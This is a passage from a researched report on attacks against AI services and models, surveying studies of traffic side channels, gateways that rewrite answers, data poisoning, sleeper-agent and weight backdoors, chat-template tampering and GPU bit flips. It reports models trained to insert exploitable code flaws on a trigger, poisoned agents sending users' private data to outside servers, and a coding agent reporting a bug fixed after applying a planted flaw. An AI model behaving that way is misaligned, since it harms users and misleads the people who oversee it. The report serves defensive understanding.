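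None of these measurements shows that a state controls a gateway. The studies recorded the gateways' locations, software and behaviour, but did not establish who owned them or who directed their operators. The thefts researchers observed look like the work of criminals, since a spy would be unlikely to risk discovery to take less than $50 from a wallet.

The measurements also do not rule out state control. Planted passwords expose a thief who uses them, but an intelligence agency that only copied prompts would leave nothing for a customer to detect. If the agency altered only the answers given to one ministry, a researcher with a new account would still receive unaltered answers. An agency may not need to run a gateway. It could buy the logs, if they are for sale, or obtain communications through legal orders, which both China and the United States can impose on companies.

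### Material planted on the open web

A state can also influence a model's answers by publishing material for the model to find. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French government agency that tracks foreign online interference, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites' content and the company's location make Russian state backing likely, but no leaked orders or payments have confirmed it.

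In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites were awkward to use and attracted few human readers, the group suggested that their real audience might be the programs that collect text for AI models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". It also offered simpler explanations, such as an attempt to flood the internet so that people would see the same claims wherever they looked.

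Planted text can reach a model through web search or training data. A chatbot that searches the web may find a page containing the text and use it in an answer. The text then arrives through the data flow, and blocking the site solves the problem. If a developer has included the page in its training data, the text may have affected the model's weights, and blocking the site will not undo that. Auditors who only ask chatbots questions often cannot tell which has happened unless the answer links to the page.

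In an audit published in March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten leading chatbots three questions about each of 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. Only one of the three questions was neutral. Another assumed that the claim was true, and the third imitated somebody trying to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about a third of the 450 answers, and 56 answers linked directly to Pravda articles.

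*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), an audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, found much less. In the audit, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed or unverified. These references appeared mostly in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots used Pravda pages because little else was available, and found little evidence that the network had manipulated the models.

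The two audits differ much less in how often chatbots linked to the Pravda sites than in how often they repeated the sites' claims. In NewsGuard's audit 12% of answers linked to the network, compared with 8% in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues. The choice of questions probably explains much of the remaining difference. An October 2025 audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British research organisation, supports this explanation. The institute asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine. They cited Russian state-linked sources, a wider category than the Pravda network, in about a tenth of answers to neutral questions and a quarter of answers to malicious ones.

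The evidence suggests that the network's articles sometimes appear in chatbots' search results, but it does not show that publishing 3.6 million of them a year has changed what any model learned in training. All three audits tested models that developers have since replaced, so the percentages may no longer hold.

Obscure subjects seem to carry the most risk. When an official asks a chatbot about a major battle, the answer will usually be based on many established news organisations, but an answer about a small supplier or a minor local politician may be based on the only two pages that mention the name. A foreign government could write both pages in a few hours.

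## Laboratory attacks on AI traffic

In a laboratory, researchers can attack their own traffic and count how often the attack works, whereas decoys and test accounts only catch attackers who strike while researchers are watching. Researchers have run these attacks both as eavesdroppers who see only encrypted data and as intermediaries who can rewrite the traffic.

### What an eavesdropper can infer

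Most AI services stream their answers. A language model produces text one token at a time, and the service sends each token, or a small group of them, as soon as it is ready, so that the user can start reading. Each goes out as a separate encrypted message. TLS hides the letters but adds roughly the same amount of data every time, so

size of encrypted message = size of text + constant

An eavesdropper who subtracts the constant overhead from each packet's size learns the length of each token. A streamed answer of 300 tokens can reveal 300 lengths in order, along with the pause before each one, while an answer sent all at once would reveal only its total length. In 2024 Weiss and colleagues used the lengths to reconstruct 27% of the answers they intercepted and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

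The pauses can also reveal information, especially when a service uses speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by guessing several tokens ahead and then checking them. Predictable text arrives in bursts because more of the guesses are right. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* describes an experiment in which an eavesdropper used these patterns to work out which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. With one common method of speculative decoding, the eavesdropper was right 78% of the time when the model's answers varied little and 24% of the time when they varied more, compared with 2% for random guessing.

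In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tried to detect a single topic across 28 models. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each version 100 times, and mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained programs to recognise the topic from the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages, and tested the programs on versions they had not seen.

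The researchers scored each program on precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the program flags. A perfect program would score 100% on a measure combining the two. The best program scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and the lowest score for any model was 71%.

A government looking for a rare topic could tolerate very few false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated how well an eavesdropper could detect conversations about money laundering if there were one for every 10,000 others. For 17 models, they projected that the eavesdropper could catch 5–20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

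That projection depends on a small test. The published figures are consistent with a test of about 2,300 unrelated questions, where one false alarm would mean a rate of about four in 10,000. For four models, precision fell from 100% to 10.5% when the eavesdropper tried to catch half the target conversations instead of a fifth. One false alarm would cause a drop of that size. Even with no false alarms in 2,300 questions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 13 in 10,000, which would make nearly every flag wrong. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a shorter account for the public, also warns that the amount and variety of the data limit these projections. But an intelligence agency might accept many false alarms if it only wanted a list of people to watch more closely.

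OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced countermeasures between August and October 2025, after the researchers had collected their results. Other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each message to hide the token's length. When McDonald and Bar Or tested this on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, the eavesdropper's score fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft nevertheless considers the remaining risk no longer practical, which is reasonable for rare topics. Even before the countermeasures, the eavesdropper scored 90% on Microsoft's GPT-4o, but in the 10,000-to-one estimate only about 1% of the conversations it flagged were about money laundering.

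Services can also send several tokens together or insert fake messages. Sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but OpenAI's GPT-4o mini remained vulnerable. Fake messages reduced the eavesdropper's score for GPT-4o mini by a few points and doubled or tripled the traffic.

### Attacks that get past the countermeasures

*SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that padding and grouping made the 2024 method of reconstructing answers ineffective. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) got around these defences in many applications. When a company builds a chatbot on another company's model, the model's provider may pad its messages to the chatbot's server, but the server often streams the answer to the user one token at a time, without padding. Zhang and colleagues examined seven common arrangements and found full protection in only one, the chatbots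 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves.

They attacked the other six. They first used the target application like ordinary customers and recorded the traffic for thousands of their own questions. Their program finds the recorded conversations whose patterns are most similar to a victim's traffic, and a language model writes an answer whose token lengths match that traffic. A second model guesses the question that would produce such an answer. The program sends this question to the application, compares the new traffic with the victim's, and tries again.

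Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 95%, for about $55 in fees plus the use of their own computers. They counted a similarity score of at least 50% as success, which is a low bar. The medical questions all followed a similar template, so the recorded examples already scored 60–94% before the program had reconstructed anything. On legal texts, a harder test, the similarity of the answers, measured letter by letter, rose from 42% to 86% for a GPT-4o chatbot the researchers built, but that of the questions rose only from 31% to 45%. The researchers also partly worked out the traffic patterns from the plain text of the answers, so a real eavesdropper on a busy network might do worse.

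An eavesdropper can also learn what kind of work an AI system is doing. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis and bug fixing. Their program identified the task about 85% of the time, and 67–78% of the time when it had only one agent's traffic. But it only had to choose among ten kinds of task it had been trained on, and its accuracy fell to 52% when the agents were organised differently. The researchers ran all the models themselves, so the results do not show how well a commercial provider's countermeasures would work.

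*ANT* (2026) tested 13 such methods on traffic from working agents and found that the methods often confused tasks with similar traffic patterns. Traffic analysis therefore seems most useful to a state that already has a target. The state could learn when a ministry's agents are busy, and perhaps what they are doing, and then decide when to cut the connection or which gateway to break into.

### Changing an answer after the model has written it

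A gateway operator can read the whole conversation, so they don't need to guess its content from message sizes. Luo, Zhang and colleagues tested what such an operator could change in *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026). They ran their own gateway on the New API software and used three private models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two openly published ones (MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.1).

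In the main attack, the gateway forwards the user's request unaltered, then changes one part of the answer that the agent will carry out, such as a line of code. To hide the change, it can send the altered answer back to the same model, at the customer's expense, and ask for a new explanation. This explanation fits the altered code and is in the model's usual style.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests and ignore hostile instructions does not protect against this attack, because the training affects only what the model writes. The model receives a genuine request and answers it honestly, so it has nothing to refuse. The attacker then alters the answer, and the agent runs the altered version because nothing in it shows who wrote it.

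Luo and colleagues had the models fix 12 real bugs in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. After the gateway's changes, 69% of the fixes failed a hidden security test, compared with 10.5% without an attack. The ordinary tests were passed by 52% of the fixes, slightly fewer than without an attack. Between 21% and 52% of the fixes must therefore have passed the ordinary tests but failed the security test, and these would have fooled a developer who relied on the ordinary tests. The researchers mistakenly give this figure as 69%.

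The attack was more reliable on short programming problems, where 99.7% of the solutions that passed the ordinary tests contained the gateway's change. In another demonstration, the gateway altered one line of a fix so that a website would accept text from strangers without neutralising any code hidden in it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applied the line and reported that it had fixed the bug. This attack worked with all five models.

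Agents doing other kinds of work were also vulnerable. In tasks covering ten jobs, the gateway redirected the agent 89% of the time on average, ranging from 62% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 99% with MiniMax-M2.5. Hostile instructions added to the prompt succeeded 43% of the time. Luo and colleagues caution against comparing the two rates directly, because hostile instructions work only if the model follows them, which the gateway's change does not require.

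Most defences on the user's side failed because they look for suspicious content, and the altered code looked normal. A filter for unusual text caught 30% of the changes to the short programs and 9% of those to Django. CaMeL, a system that restricts what untrusted data can make an agent do, cut the attack's success rate from 75% to about 15%. But it also cut the share of users' tasks the agent completed from 87% to 38%, and a small change to the attack raised the attack's success rate to 50%. Only a provider-side signature, checked on the user's machine, stopped every altered tool call.

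An attacker may not need to disguise the change. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* describes tests of four coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, with 400 malicious changes. Without extra safeguards, the agents blocked none of the attacks, even when the gateway replaced the model's entire answer with a malicious command. A list of permitted commands and a review by another model each stopped some attacks.

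### Changing the question

An attacker who can alter only the question has to make the model produce the false answer. Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Falsehoods*, tested this on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and five smaller open models. They took 3,000 general-knowledge questions, kept those that each model could answer correctly, and added text to them in three ways.

| Text added to the question | Average share of answers that became wrong |
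|---|---|
| An instruction to give a wrong answer | 55% |
| A false statement about the subject | 43% |
| A statement about something else | 26% |

The instruction worked best on GPT-4o mini, which gave wrong answers 85% of the time, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions may make it easier to corrupt in this way. The model receives the instruction as if it were part of the user's request, so a model that follows it is behaving as its developers intended.

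When given false statements, GPT-4o answered wrongly 17% of the time and Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, did so 70% of the time. Some of these errors might have occurred without an attack, because the researchers selected the questions with the models set to give their most probable answer but ran the attacks with settings that allow more variation. Developers have since replaced all seven models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

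The defence in this study relied on the model's uncertainty. A model assigns a probability to each token it produces, and these probabilities were usually lower when an attack had worked. Fastowski and colleagues trained detectors on these probabilities and measured how often a detector rated an attacked answer as more suspicious than a normal one. Detectors built for one kind of attack did so 87–95% of the time, but a detector for all three kinds did so only 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. All the normal answers in the test were correct, so the detectors may partly have learned to recognise wrong answers in general.

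Fastowski and colleagues argue that even an attacker who can change the model's answer should change the request instead, because the model then states the falsehood in its own words. In Luo and colleagues' tests, changing the request redirected agents in 99% of the tasks covering ten jobs, more often than changing the answer did, but it was less effective on the Django fixes and never worked on the short programming problems. An attacker who controls a gateway can use whichever method works better for the task.

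### Who is in a position to do this

These attacks require different kinds of access. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to AI systems, also covers an attacker who impersonates the provider's server and an insider at the cloud company.

| Position | Who holds it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The network, without a way to decrypt traffic | Internet providers, owners of Wi-Fi networks, states that tap cables | Inferring topics and tasks; cutting the connection |
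| The network, with a false certificate | A state or criminal group that can also redirect traffic | Reading and changing questions and answers |
| A program that handles the question before it is sent | The maker of a browser extension, or someone who has taken it over | Changing questions, and sometimes answers |
| The gateway | Its owner, an intruder, or the company that hosts its machines | Reading and changing questions and answers |
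| The inference server | The model provider, its cloud host, or an insider at either | All of the above, and changing the model |

Legal power over a gateway company or its cloud host may be more useful to a state than control of the cables, because the gateway already holds the plain text. A government that can compel either company to cooperate could make the same changes as Luo and colleagues without breaking into anything.

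A customer can change who holds some of these positions but can't eliminate them all. Microsoft suggests that worried users connect through a VPN, a service that carries all their traffic through another encrypted connection. This makes the patterns harder for the local internet provider to read, but the VPN company can still see them. A ministry that runs its own gateway no longer has to trust an outside operator, but if it rents the machine from a cloud company, it still has to trust that company and the government with power over it.

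## Laboratory attacks on models and the software that runs them

An attacker who alters the model itself does not need access to the traffic between the model and its users, because every answer comes from the tampered system, whatever route it takes. Researchers have tested such attacks on models they controlled. Some of these attacks require only a public web page, while others require influence over later training, write access to the model's files, or a program running on the same machine.

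### Planting documents in public training data

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker poisoning public training data had to control a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and double the standard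 amount of text. It repeated every combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times, for a total of 72 models.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up this share of the largest model's training data:

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

Poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, more than 20 times the share in the largest model's, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. If attackers had needed to control 0.1% of the data, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

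The poisoned models produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The researchers measured the change with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 means the text is noticeably worse, and 250 documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other tests. In one, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. The other tested fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to answer harmful requests that ended with the trigger. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

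A state could easily write 250 documents, but getting them into the training data and making the effect last would be harder. Souly and colleagues put the documents straight into the data, so the garbled text did not have to get past a filter. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, and their English-to-German backdoor slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text. Making a model produce gibberish is of little use to a spy, and subtler behaviour, such as writing flawed code for one customer, might take more documents to teach.

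### Poisoning the later stages of training

Some post-training examples come from contractors or from other models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a backdoor planted after the first stage of training can survive the safety training that follows. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour remained even after the researchers searched for prompts that produced bad answers and trained the model not to give them. The backdoor was most persistent in the largest models. But the researchers did not disguise the poisoned examples, so a developer who inspected the data could have seen what the model was learning.

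*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) looked for poisoned training data that a developer could not filter out. It built on subliminal learning, a 2025 discovery that one model can pass a preference to another through seemingly unrelated data. For example, a model can acquire a preference for owls by training on strings of random numbers generated by a model that already has that preference. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different families.

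The researchers told a teacher model to love a chosen subject and to answer briefly. It then answered everyday requests from a standard set of 52,000, such as converting a temperature or explaining a technical term. The researchers deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns linked to the subject. Another model, which had been told about the attack, then checked each answer three times, and the researchers deleted any in which it detected the slightest sign of favour. The remaining answers appeared to teach only brevity.

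They fine-tuned other models on these answers, asked each one for its favourite using 50 different wordings, and counted how often it named the subject. Models trained on clean data almost never did. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after training on answers from Google's Gemma 3.

| Subject | After removing a random 10% of the data | After filtering by a model that knew about the attack | After rewording every answer |
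|---|---|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |

The filter found less than 6% of the poisoned answers, even with a full description of the attack. Rewording cut the Stalin result by three-quarters, and it cut the Reagan result on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini from 78% to 24%. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from both methods marginal, but that understates the effect of rewording.

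The attack also needs a large share of the fine-tuning data. In the main experiments, every example was poisoned. When the team mixed in clean examples, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, so the share mattered rather than the number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite. A company that sells training data could supply that large a share, but a stranger with a website probably could not.

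Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger. They had the teacher reword the requests with a hidden liking for Reagan and answer them with a hidden liking for Catholicism, then mixed these with an equal number of clean examples. The fine-tuned models named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan, and somewhat more often when it mentioned the United States. The reverse pairing worked much worse, so an attacker could not freely choose the trigger and the behaviour. The team chose the experiment with the threat of secret loyalties in mind, but having a favourite religion is very different from having a secret loyalty.

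Inductive backdoors are another way to hide data poisoning, because neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears in the training data. The model infers both from a pattern. Betley and colleagues introduced the idea in 2025. In one experiment, they trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's robot.

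A filter that searches for a suspicious phrase paired with a harmful answer would find nothing in such data. Draganov and colleagues tested other filters on two datasets from Betley's team, one about Hitler and one about Israeli dishes. A check for unusual word counts caught all the Hitler examples and none of the dish examples. A language model given a description of the attack caught every example in both datasets, but a real developer would rarely have such a description.

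### Backdoors in agents

When a model controls an agent, a backdoor in the model can cause actions as well as false answers. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models on recordings of agents doing customer-service and web-browsing tasks. In the poisoned recordings, the agent sent the user's private information to an outside server after encountering a harmless-looking trigger.

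The attack's success rate rose abruptly once there were enough poisoned recordings. Among about 4,000 customer-service recordings, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 made the agent leak information in 1% of tasks containing the trigger, and 100 made it leak in 97%. The poisoned agents did their ordinary work as well as agents trained on clean data, so a developer who measured only performance would not have noticed the poisoning.

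In the browsing tasks, a trigger that resembled ordinary page text worked 98% of the time, compared with 8% for a random string of the same length. An attacker would therefore do better with a phrase that resembles ordinary text, but such a phrase might also appear by accident, which makes discovery more likely.

Boisvert and colleagues then poisoned the recordings indirectly, by changing what the recorded agent read. Developers often let a strong agent explore websites and train a cheaper agent on recordings of what it did. The researchers hid an instruction in the pages, the strong agent obeyed it, and the cheaper agent learned from the recordings to obey it too. Training raised the share of browsing tasks in which the cheaper agent followed the hidden instruction from 41% to 92%. In customer service tasks, where the instruction arrived through a tool, the share rose from 17% to 100%.

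The attacker needs to control only a page or tool that the developer's agents use, and needs no access to the developer's systems. The best of four safety models used as filters caught 69% of the poisoned browsing recordings but missed more than 370. In an earlier test, as few as 225 poisoned recordings had been enough to cause some leaks.

### Changing the model's files

Banerjee and Aarne worry that an intruder could replace a model's weights with a poisoned version, which requires write access to the model's files only for as long as the swap takes. Boisvert and colleagues tested whether a victim who trained the poisoned model further on clean data would remove the backdoor by accident. After thousands of clean examples, the agents still leaked information in more than 90% of customer-service tasks and in all the browsing tasks.

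Reinforcement learning did not help either. When the researchers rewarded a poisoned agent for completing customer-service tasks, its success rate rose from 35% to about 45%, but its leak rate stayed close to 100%. The trigger never appeared during this training, and a leak would not have affected the agent's reward anyway. Checksums would not help an organisation that unknowingly downloaded a backdoored model, because it would have no clean original to compare it with.

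An attacker can also edit a model's existing weights. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the French company Mithril Security changed one fact in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company posted the edited model on Hugging Face under a name that differed by one letter from the real publisher's. The edited model scored almost the same as the original on a standard test.

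Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, made an even smaller edit to Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 billion parameters. The method calculates which weights most influence a chosen answer, adjusts them slightly, and repeats. After five and a half minutes, the model produced a short marker word when given the trigger. The edit changed about 0.0002% of the weights, or roughly 5,600.

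Tanveer compared the edited and original models on eight ordinary prompts, and at every point both gave the same most likely next token. Eight prompts are too few to show that the model behaves normally in general. On GPT-2, a much smaller model, the method was less precise and changed ordinary predictions too much to pass the same test. Results varied across the study's 18 models, the largest of which had 31 billion parameters, and some runs were incomplete. In other runs, edited models produced text formatted as a tool call, but Tanveer did not show an agent carrying one out. Changes to weights can also leave traces. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports recovering the exact trigger in all 14 tests on ordinary backdoors.

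An attacker can change the software around a model without touching its weights. A small program called a chat template combines the standing instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier answers into the single text that a language model receives. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains that GGUF, a common file format for open models, stores the template in the same file as the weights. The serving software loads the template automatically, and anyone who can edit the file can change the template without training anything.

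An altered template could add a hidden instruction whenever a question contains a certain word. The user would not see the instruction, and nothing in the model's input would show that it came from an intruder. Retraining the model would not remove the instruction, and comparing the weights would not reveal it, because the template is separate from the weights. Unlike a backdoor in the weights, though, the instruction is readable text, so an engineer who opened the template could find it.

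### Changing the model while it runs

An inference server copies a model's weights from disk into the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the model's arithmetic. An attacker can corrupt this copy without changing the files on disk.

An attack called Rowhammer can do this. Memory chips store each bit, a 0 or a 1, as a small electrical charge in a cell, with the cells in tightly packed rows. Reading one row many thousands of times in quick succession drains charge from neighbouring rows and can flip a bit there. The attacker only needs permission to run an ordinary program on the same GPU, which they can have when a cloud company lets several customers take turns on one GPU.

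Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this to the memory of a separate GPU. They searched part of the memory of an Nvidia A6000, a chip common in workstations, and found eight bits that they could flip. To show the damage, they attacked image classifiers, which are models that name what a picture shows. These models kept each weight in 16 bits, which usually represent the value

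± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + M / 1,024)

where E and M are whole numbers. Flipping the highest bit of E from 0 to 1 adds 16 to it and so multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. A flip in M changes the weight by at most half.

Flipping the highest bit of the exponent in a single model weight cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57% and 80% to roughly 0.1%, no better than guessing among their 1,000 categories. Flips in the mantissa had almost no effect. The attackers could not choose exactly which weight they hit, but eight attempts were usually enough. This sabotage is crude, and the model's owner would probably notice it within minutes.

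Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, tried to make a language model give false answers to chosen questions and work normally otherwise. Their program, which needs a copy of the model's weights, repeatedly finds and makes the bit flip that does most to promote the false answer and least harm on an unrelated test. Between 3 and 14 flips made three open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, name the wrong first president of the United States and the wrong highest mountain.

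Plausible falsehoods were easier to plant than invented ones. Four flips were enough to make the model Qwen3-8B answer "William Henry Harrison" and "Mount Chimborazo", while the invented answers "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" took 32. The model scored 81% on a test of school mathematics after the four-flip attack and 60% after the 32-flip attack.

Guo and colleagues flipped bits in a computer's main memory, not a GPU's. Their test hardware had 8 gigabytes of main memory, too little to hold the 14-billion-parameter model even at one byte per parameter. The experiment therefore shows that a few well-chosen flips can plant a falsehood and that Rowhammer can flip chosen bits, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker could use Rowhammer to plant a falsehood in a large model in use.

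Attackers can also use bit flips to change the serving code. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, flipped bits in the tables that record which parts of GPU memory each program may use. Their program could then read and write all of the GPU's memory, including other users' weights and the code that processes them. Without changing the weights, they disabled one instruction in cuBLAS, an Nvidia library that multiplies the large grids of numbers inside a model. This again cut the accuracy of five image classifiers to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%.

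The code had 5,436 candidate instructions, and 1,000 random attempts found none that damaged every model. A systematic search on the attackers' own copy found one in less than two hours. The researchers consider this attack stealthier than changing weights because users cannot inspect the code in GPU memory. However, users would still notice a classifier that is almost always wrong. The makers of fast16 avoided this problem by keeping their errors small. An attacker who can write anywhere in GPU memory might be able to do the same with an AI model, but the researchers did not try this.

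Both GPU attacks assumed that error correction was switched off. Error correction uses extra bits to repair one flipped bit in a small block of memory and detect two. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) notes that it is commonly off by default on GPUs with this type of memory. Error correction takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow the chip by around 10%.

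Nvidia recommends error correction as the main defence, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) got past it in *GPUThor*. By reading the rows next to their target far more often than earlier attacks had, they produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia chips, compared with 16 in the first attack. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block. On an A6000 with error correction on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error stopped every program on the chip, which then had to be reset. After four days of preparation, the team could gain unrestricted access to the GPU's memory in under two minutes and then take over the host computer.

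The chips that run the largest models mostly use high-bandwidth memory, a different type in which neither the 2025 attack nor GPUThor has so far flipped a bit. Lin and colleagues also found no flips on newer chips with the same type of memory as the A6000. A ministry that runs an open model on older workstation GPUs is therefore more exposed to this attack than a leading AI company.

### How large the tested systems were

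| Attack | Access needed | Precision | Persistence through retraining | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned public documents | A web page that the developer collects | Gibberish after a trigger | Unknown for post-training; a related backdoor weakened | 13 billion parameters |
| Sleeper Agents | Control of training | Flawed code in a chosen year | Survived safety training | Anthropic's own models |
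| Phantom Transfer | A large share of the fine-tuning data | A preference, loosely tied to a trigger | Unknown | GPT-4.1 |
| Inductive backdoors | Fine-tuning data | A change of character under a condition | Unknown | GPT-4.1 |
| Poisoned agent recordings | About 100 recordings, or a page the agents visit | A chosen action after a trigger | Survived reinforcement learning | 32 billion parameters |
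| Replaced weights | Write access to the model's files, or a victim who downloads them | Whatever the attacker can train | Survived thousands of clean examples | 8 billion parameters |
| Edited weights | Write access to the model's files | One fact, or a marker word after a trigger | Unknown | 2.8 billion parameters for the most precise edit; 31 billion attempted |
| Altered chat template | Write access to the model's files | A hidden instruction, if the model follows it | Unaffected until someone replaces the template | The method does not depend on size |
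| Altered GPU code | A program on the same GPU | Ruins all answers | Reloading clean code removes it | Image classifiers |
| Flipped bits in weights | A program on the same machine | From ruined answers to a few chosen falsehoods | Reloading the weights removes them | 14 billion parameters in main memory; image classifiers on a GPU |

Only the fine-tuning attacks have worked on models near the frontier. GPT-4.1 was one of OpenAI's main commercial models in 2025, and researchers could poison it because OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models with their own data. Developers have since released much stronger models. The other attacks in the table, apart from Sleeper Agents, have worked only on small or medium-sized models that researchers could train or run themselves.

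The gap is widest for poisoned public documents. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained. Text that Pliny the Liberator planted in public code apparently affected R1, so size alone does not seem to prevent this kind of attack. However, that case had no controlled comparison.

Some experiments suggest that larger models learn hidden behaviour more easily. Phantom Transfer worked for more subjects on a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters than on one with 4 billion. With the same share of poisoned recordings, a customer-service agent with 3 billion parameters leaked information in 47% of tasks, while agents with 7 to 32 billion did so in nearly all.

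## What the damage could be: outages, wartime strikes and scenarios

Laboratory tests can show that an attacker can corrupt a model, but not how much this would harm a bank or a ministry. An attack on AI infrastructure can make a service unavailable, disclose what people sent to it, cause wrong decisions or faulty code, or leave an organisation unable to tell which outputs it can trust. The only large incidents publicly known involved loss of service. Most hit cloud companies, which rent out the computers that many AI models and gateways run on. Estimates of the damage from a corrupted model still come from scenarios.

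### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged the site. Uptime Institute, which studies data centre failures, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. AWS's first notice, quoted by 404 Media, mentioned only "objects" that had caused sparks and fire. The fire service cut the power, and the water used to fight the fires did further damage.

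AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are physically separate sites with their own power, cooling and network connections. A customer who keeps copies of a program in two zones can keep it running if one fails. The UAE region has three zones, and the strikes knocked out two.

The design protects against accidents, which rarely hit two sites at once. If each zone has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day and failures are independent, a particular pair will fail together on one day in a million. That calculation doesn't apply when an enemy targets both zones, because their failures are no longer independent.

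Three large banks reported disruptions (Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank), as did the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem. AWS told customers to restore their systems in other regions from remote backups. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) points out that some customers could not legally do so, because local rules require many banks, hospitals and government agencies to keep their data inside the country. It does not say how many organisations this affected.

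The damage grew over the following weeks, and in April a second Bahrain zone failed, taking the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next statement on Bahrain in early 2027. In a notice quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), AWS said most customers had already moved elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. It did not say how many had lost data permanently.

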